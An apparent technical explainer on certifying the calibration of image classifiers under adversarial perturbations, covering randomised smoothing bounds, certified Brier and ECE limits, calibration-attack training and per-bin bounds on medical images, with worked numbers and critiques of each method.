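It is hard to prove anything directly about how a large network responds to small changes. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by building a new classifier whose output can change only slowly. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, and averages the probabilities:

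$$\bar f_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_k(x + \delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If an attacker shifts the image by much less than the noise does, the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the average cannot move far. Kumar and colleagues turn this into exact limits. If the smoothed confidence is z, then after any perturbation with an l2 norm of at most R, the same class has an average probability between

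$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For a confidence of 0.8, with σ = 0.25 and R = 0.1, R/σ is 0.4 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.84, so the limits on the confidence are Φ(0.44) = 0.67 and Φ(1.24) = 0.89. The lower limit is above one half, so the predicted label cannot change either. At R = 0.21 the lower limit reaches 0.5, and this argument no longer rules out a change of label.

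Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and widened the limits to allow for sampling error, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the corresponding procedure for labels. A first batch of noisy copies is used to find the most common label, and a second, larger batch gives a lower limit on how often it occurs. If that limit is not above 50%, the classifier abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the label can be certified only up to a radius of about 3.8σ. The developer also has to train the network on noisy images, or it will do badly on the noisy copies.

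The simple limits can be wider than necessary because they use only the average confidence. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that reports 0.55 on every noisy copy. The formula must also hold for a network that reports 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, whose average could drop to 0.5 after a perturbation of 0.13σ. Their tighter method measures the share of copies that exceed each of several confidence levels and computes a separate limit for each share. In this example it would guarantee a confidence of 0.55 for a perturbation of any size, apart from sampling error.

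However, Kumar and colleagues warn that none of this guarantees calibration. A confidence that provably stays between 0.67 and 0.89 is still misleading if the model is right only half the time.

### From confidence limits to a Brier score

Emde and colleagues combine these limits with the true labels of a test set. If the certificate fixes a prediction's label, it also fixes whether the prediction is correct. The worst top-label Brier score then has every correct prediction at its lower limit $l_n$ and every wrong one at its upper limit $u_n$:

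$$\max \mathrm{Brier}_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{n\ \text{correct}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{n\ \text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

Consider ten predictions at 0.8, eight of them correct, with the limits of 0.67 and 0.89 from above. The worst score is

$$0.8 \times 0.33^2 + 0.2 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.25$$

It is 0.16 without an attack. With four classes, the label constraint alone would allow it to reach 0.65, so the certificate rules out most of the possible increase.

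In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified Brier score of networks smoothed with little noise roughly doubled by a radius of 0.25. The score of networks smoothed with more noise rose by less than half, but it was worse at small radii.

### Why ECE is harder

The confidences that give the worst Brier score may not give the worst ECE, because errors in the same bin can cancel. Finding the maximum ECE means choosing both a bin and a confidence for each prediction. Ten predictions and 15 bins allow up to 577 billion bin assignments.

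Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation over yes-or-no choices and continuous values together. Let $a_{n,m}$ be 1 if prediction n goes into bin m and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{n,m}$ be its confidence there. The program maximises

$$\frac{|C_1 - Z_1| + \dots + |C_M - Z_M|}{N}, \qquad C_m = \sum_n a_{n,m}\,c_n, \quad Z_m = \sum_n a_{n,m}\,z_{n,m}$$

where $C_m$ counts the correct predictions in bin m and $Z_m$ adds up the confidences of all the predictions there.

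Each prediction must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin and the limits certified for that prediction. The solver starts with every prediction spread evenly over the bins and gradually forces the assignments to 0 or 1. It took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions on one graphics card, and found values up to about 0.2 higher than those found by gradient ascent on a differentiable version of ECE.

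The solver can miss the maximum and return a value that is too low, so Emde and colleagues call the result an approximate certificate. Their Brier bound also gives a strict one. ECE cannot exceed the average gap between confidence and correctness, which cannot exceed the square root of the average squared gap. ECE is therefore at most the square root of the worst Brier score. The last column below shows this bound for some of their CIFAR-10 networks, which had already undergone adversarial training adapted to smoothing.

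| Radius R | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Solver's worst ECE | Worst Brier score | Strict ceiling on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 84.3% | 0.111 | 0.091 | 0.302 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 76.5% | 0.279 | 0.112 | 0.335 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 57.6% | 0.497 | 0.289 | 0.537 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 37.2% | 0.646 | 0.465 | 0.682 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly under attack. At a radius of 1, the highest ECE that the confidence limits permit is between 0.646 and 0.682, so the approximation hardly matters. At a radius of 0.05, it could be between 0.111 and 0.302. Averaging the largest gaps directly would give a tighter upper bound with very little extra work, but Emde and colleagues do not report it.

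These calibration figures cover only the predictions whose labels the method can certify. The rest have no guarantee, and at larger radii they may make up most of the test set.

### Training on calibration attacks

The label-preserving attacks that Emde and colleagues ran on ordinary networks all solve one problem:

$$\max_{\|\gamma\|_p \le \epsilon,\; F(x+\gamma) = F(x)} \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f(x+\gamma), \omega\big)$$

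Here ω is either the true or the predicted class, and η is 1 to lower that class's probability or −1 to raise it. Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE is essentially the attack that lowers the true class's probability, but it takes one step, while Emde and colleagues use up to 100 steps of PGD. Increasing the bound from 2/255 to 3/255 did not strengthen the most effective attack on the ordinary ImageNet network, as calibration error was 47.2% at 2/255 and 46.9% at 3/255. But raising the true class's probability, which had improved calibration at 2/255, harmed it at 3/255, where the error was 10.6%, compared with 3.7% on clean images.

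Emde and colleagues built two further attacks against smoothed networks for use in training. One perturbs images to raise the Brier score. The other uses the mixed-integer program to choose perturbations and bins together over a batch of 2,048 images to raise ECE. They then fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on the altered images for ten epochs (passes through the training data), using the ordinary classification loss. For each kind of network, the table gives the worst ECE the solver found for the best CIFAR-10 network among those with certified accuracy within three points of the highest.

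| Training | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for smoothing | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| The same, with ten more epochs | 0.100 | 0.272 | 0.427 | 0.517 |
| Brier attacks | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.521 |
| ECE attacks | 0.101 | 0.272 | 0.422 | 0.471 |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 0.5 came from the extra epochs, whichever attack the training used. The ECE attacks clearly added to the improvement only at a radius of 1. They also helped on house numbers from street photographs, where the worst ECE at that radius fell from 0.602 to 0.497. On ImageNet the gains were one or two points, and the worst ECE at radii of 0.5 and above stayed over 0.6.

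This training adds little computing time. On CIFAR-10, generating the ECE attacks was 3.4% slower than generating the standard ones. Certification takes far longer because it runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which comes to a billion runs for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. To save time, Emde and colleagues certified only 500 images on most other datasets.

Smoothing and requiring a larger radius cause most of the loss in accuracy. On ImageNet, the highest certified accuracy was 66% at a radius of 0.05 and 22% at a radius of 3. Networks with higher certified accuracy tended to have better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large radii. Emde and colleagues suspect that certifying labels at a large radius favors a large margin between the top two classes, which encourages overconfidence.

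### Limits for each bin in medical images

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, do without smoothing. Their method works on a network that someone has already trained, and needs one gradient per image instead of 100,000 runs. For the predictions in bin k, they bound the gap between accuracy and confidence after any perturbation with an l2 norm of at most R by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2 m_k}} + L_k R$$

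The first term is the bin's gap on clean images. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality and allows for the error in estimating accuracy from $m_k$ predictions, with α = 0.05. The third contains a Lipschitz constant, $L_k$, which is the fastest rate at which confidence can change as the image changes.

Suppose 100 predictions in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 have a clean gap of 0.03, and the Lipschitz constant is 0.4. With R = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.21. It applies only to predictions between 0.74 and 0.76, because the others could leave the bin. If the Lipschitz constant were above 0.5, it would apply to no predictions in the bin.

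Fillioux and colleagues tested the method at R = 0.1 on 11 sets of medical images. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of only 28 by 28 pixels, changes each value by half a brightness step. On the eight datasets where the test images resembled those used for certification, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for two small vision transformers. However, the average distance between the bound and the measured gap was 0.32 to 0.50, so a doctor could not use the bound to tell a well-calibrated bin from one that is 30 points off. On the other three datasets, where the test images differed from those used for certification, the bound held in only 23% to 57% of bins for a ResNet-18.

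A guarantee that allows a 5% chance of error should not fail in 10% of bins. One weakness is that Fillioux and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from the gradient at the original image, although the gradient may be steeper nearby. For a two-class linear model with a confidence of 0.99 and weights with an l2 norm of 20, this estimate gives a maximum drop in confidence of 0.02 at R = 0.1, but the true drop can be 0.06 because softmax becomes steeper as confidence falls.

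The accuracy term has a different problem, which is that Hoeffding's inequality covers sampling error but not correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. Four of the five perturbations tested came from label attacks, and the fifth was random noise. For the two transformers, the bound held in 98% or 99% of bins under noise and in about 90% under FGSM and PGD. An attack that preserves labels would remove this second problem, but Fillioux and colleagues did not test one, so nobody knows how well the bound holds when the attacker targets confidence.

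### Certified limits on images already under attack

Obadinma and colleagues used Kumar and colleagues' method to compute certified lower limits on confidence for clean images and for images they had attacked. The limits did not differ significantly between the two, although the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell.

This result is encouraging for smoothing, but it does not show that smoothed confidence survives a determined attack. The attacker targeted the ordinary network, and the added noise may have disrupted a perturbation that was not designed for the smoothed one. Because the limits are similar, an operator also cannot treat an unusually low one as a warning. A certificate computed on an altered image covers the images around it, so it does not guarantee the original prediction. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that other defences are still needed because of the computational demands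 and accuracy of certification.

### The distance between certificates and attacks

Most published calibration attacks use perturbations far larger than any certificate covers. An l-infinity bound of 0.05 on a 224 × 224 colour image permits an l2 norm of up to 19.4, while the largest radius that Emde and colleagues certified on ImageNet was 3. To certify a label at 19.4 with 100,000 noisy copies, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be about 5, five times the full brightness range of a pixel, and no network could recognise much in images that noisy.

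The attacks of Emde and colleagues are small enough to compare with the worst cases computed for their smoothed networks. On ImageNet, an attack bounded by 2/255 has an l2 norm of at most 3.04. Their strongest attack at that bound produced a calibration error of 0.47 on an ordinary network and 0.14 on an adversarially trained one, while the solver's worst case for the smoothed networks at a radius of 3 was at least 0.81. On CIFAR-10, attacks with an l2 norm of up to 1.74 produced errors as high as 0.19 on the ordinary network and 0.26 on the adversarially trained one. Among the smoothed networks within three points of the highest certified accuracy, the best certified calibration error was 0.47, at a radius of only 1.

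Part of this gap comes from loose certificates. The simple smoothing limits are exact only for a network whose confidence jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and real networks are rarely close to this worst case. But the attacked and certified networks also differ, the certificates exclude predictions they cannot certify, and an l2 bound lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. The attacks may also be weaker than they could be. Separating these causes would require a strong label-preserving attack on the smoothed network, using the same images and radius as the certificate, but Emde and colleagues report attack results only for networks without smoothing.
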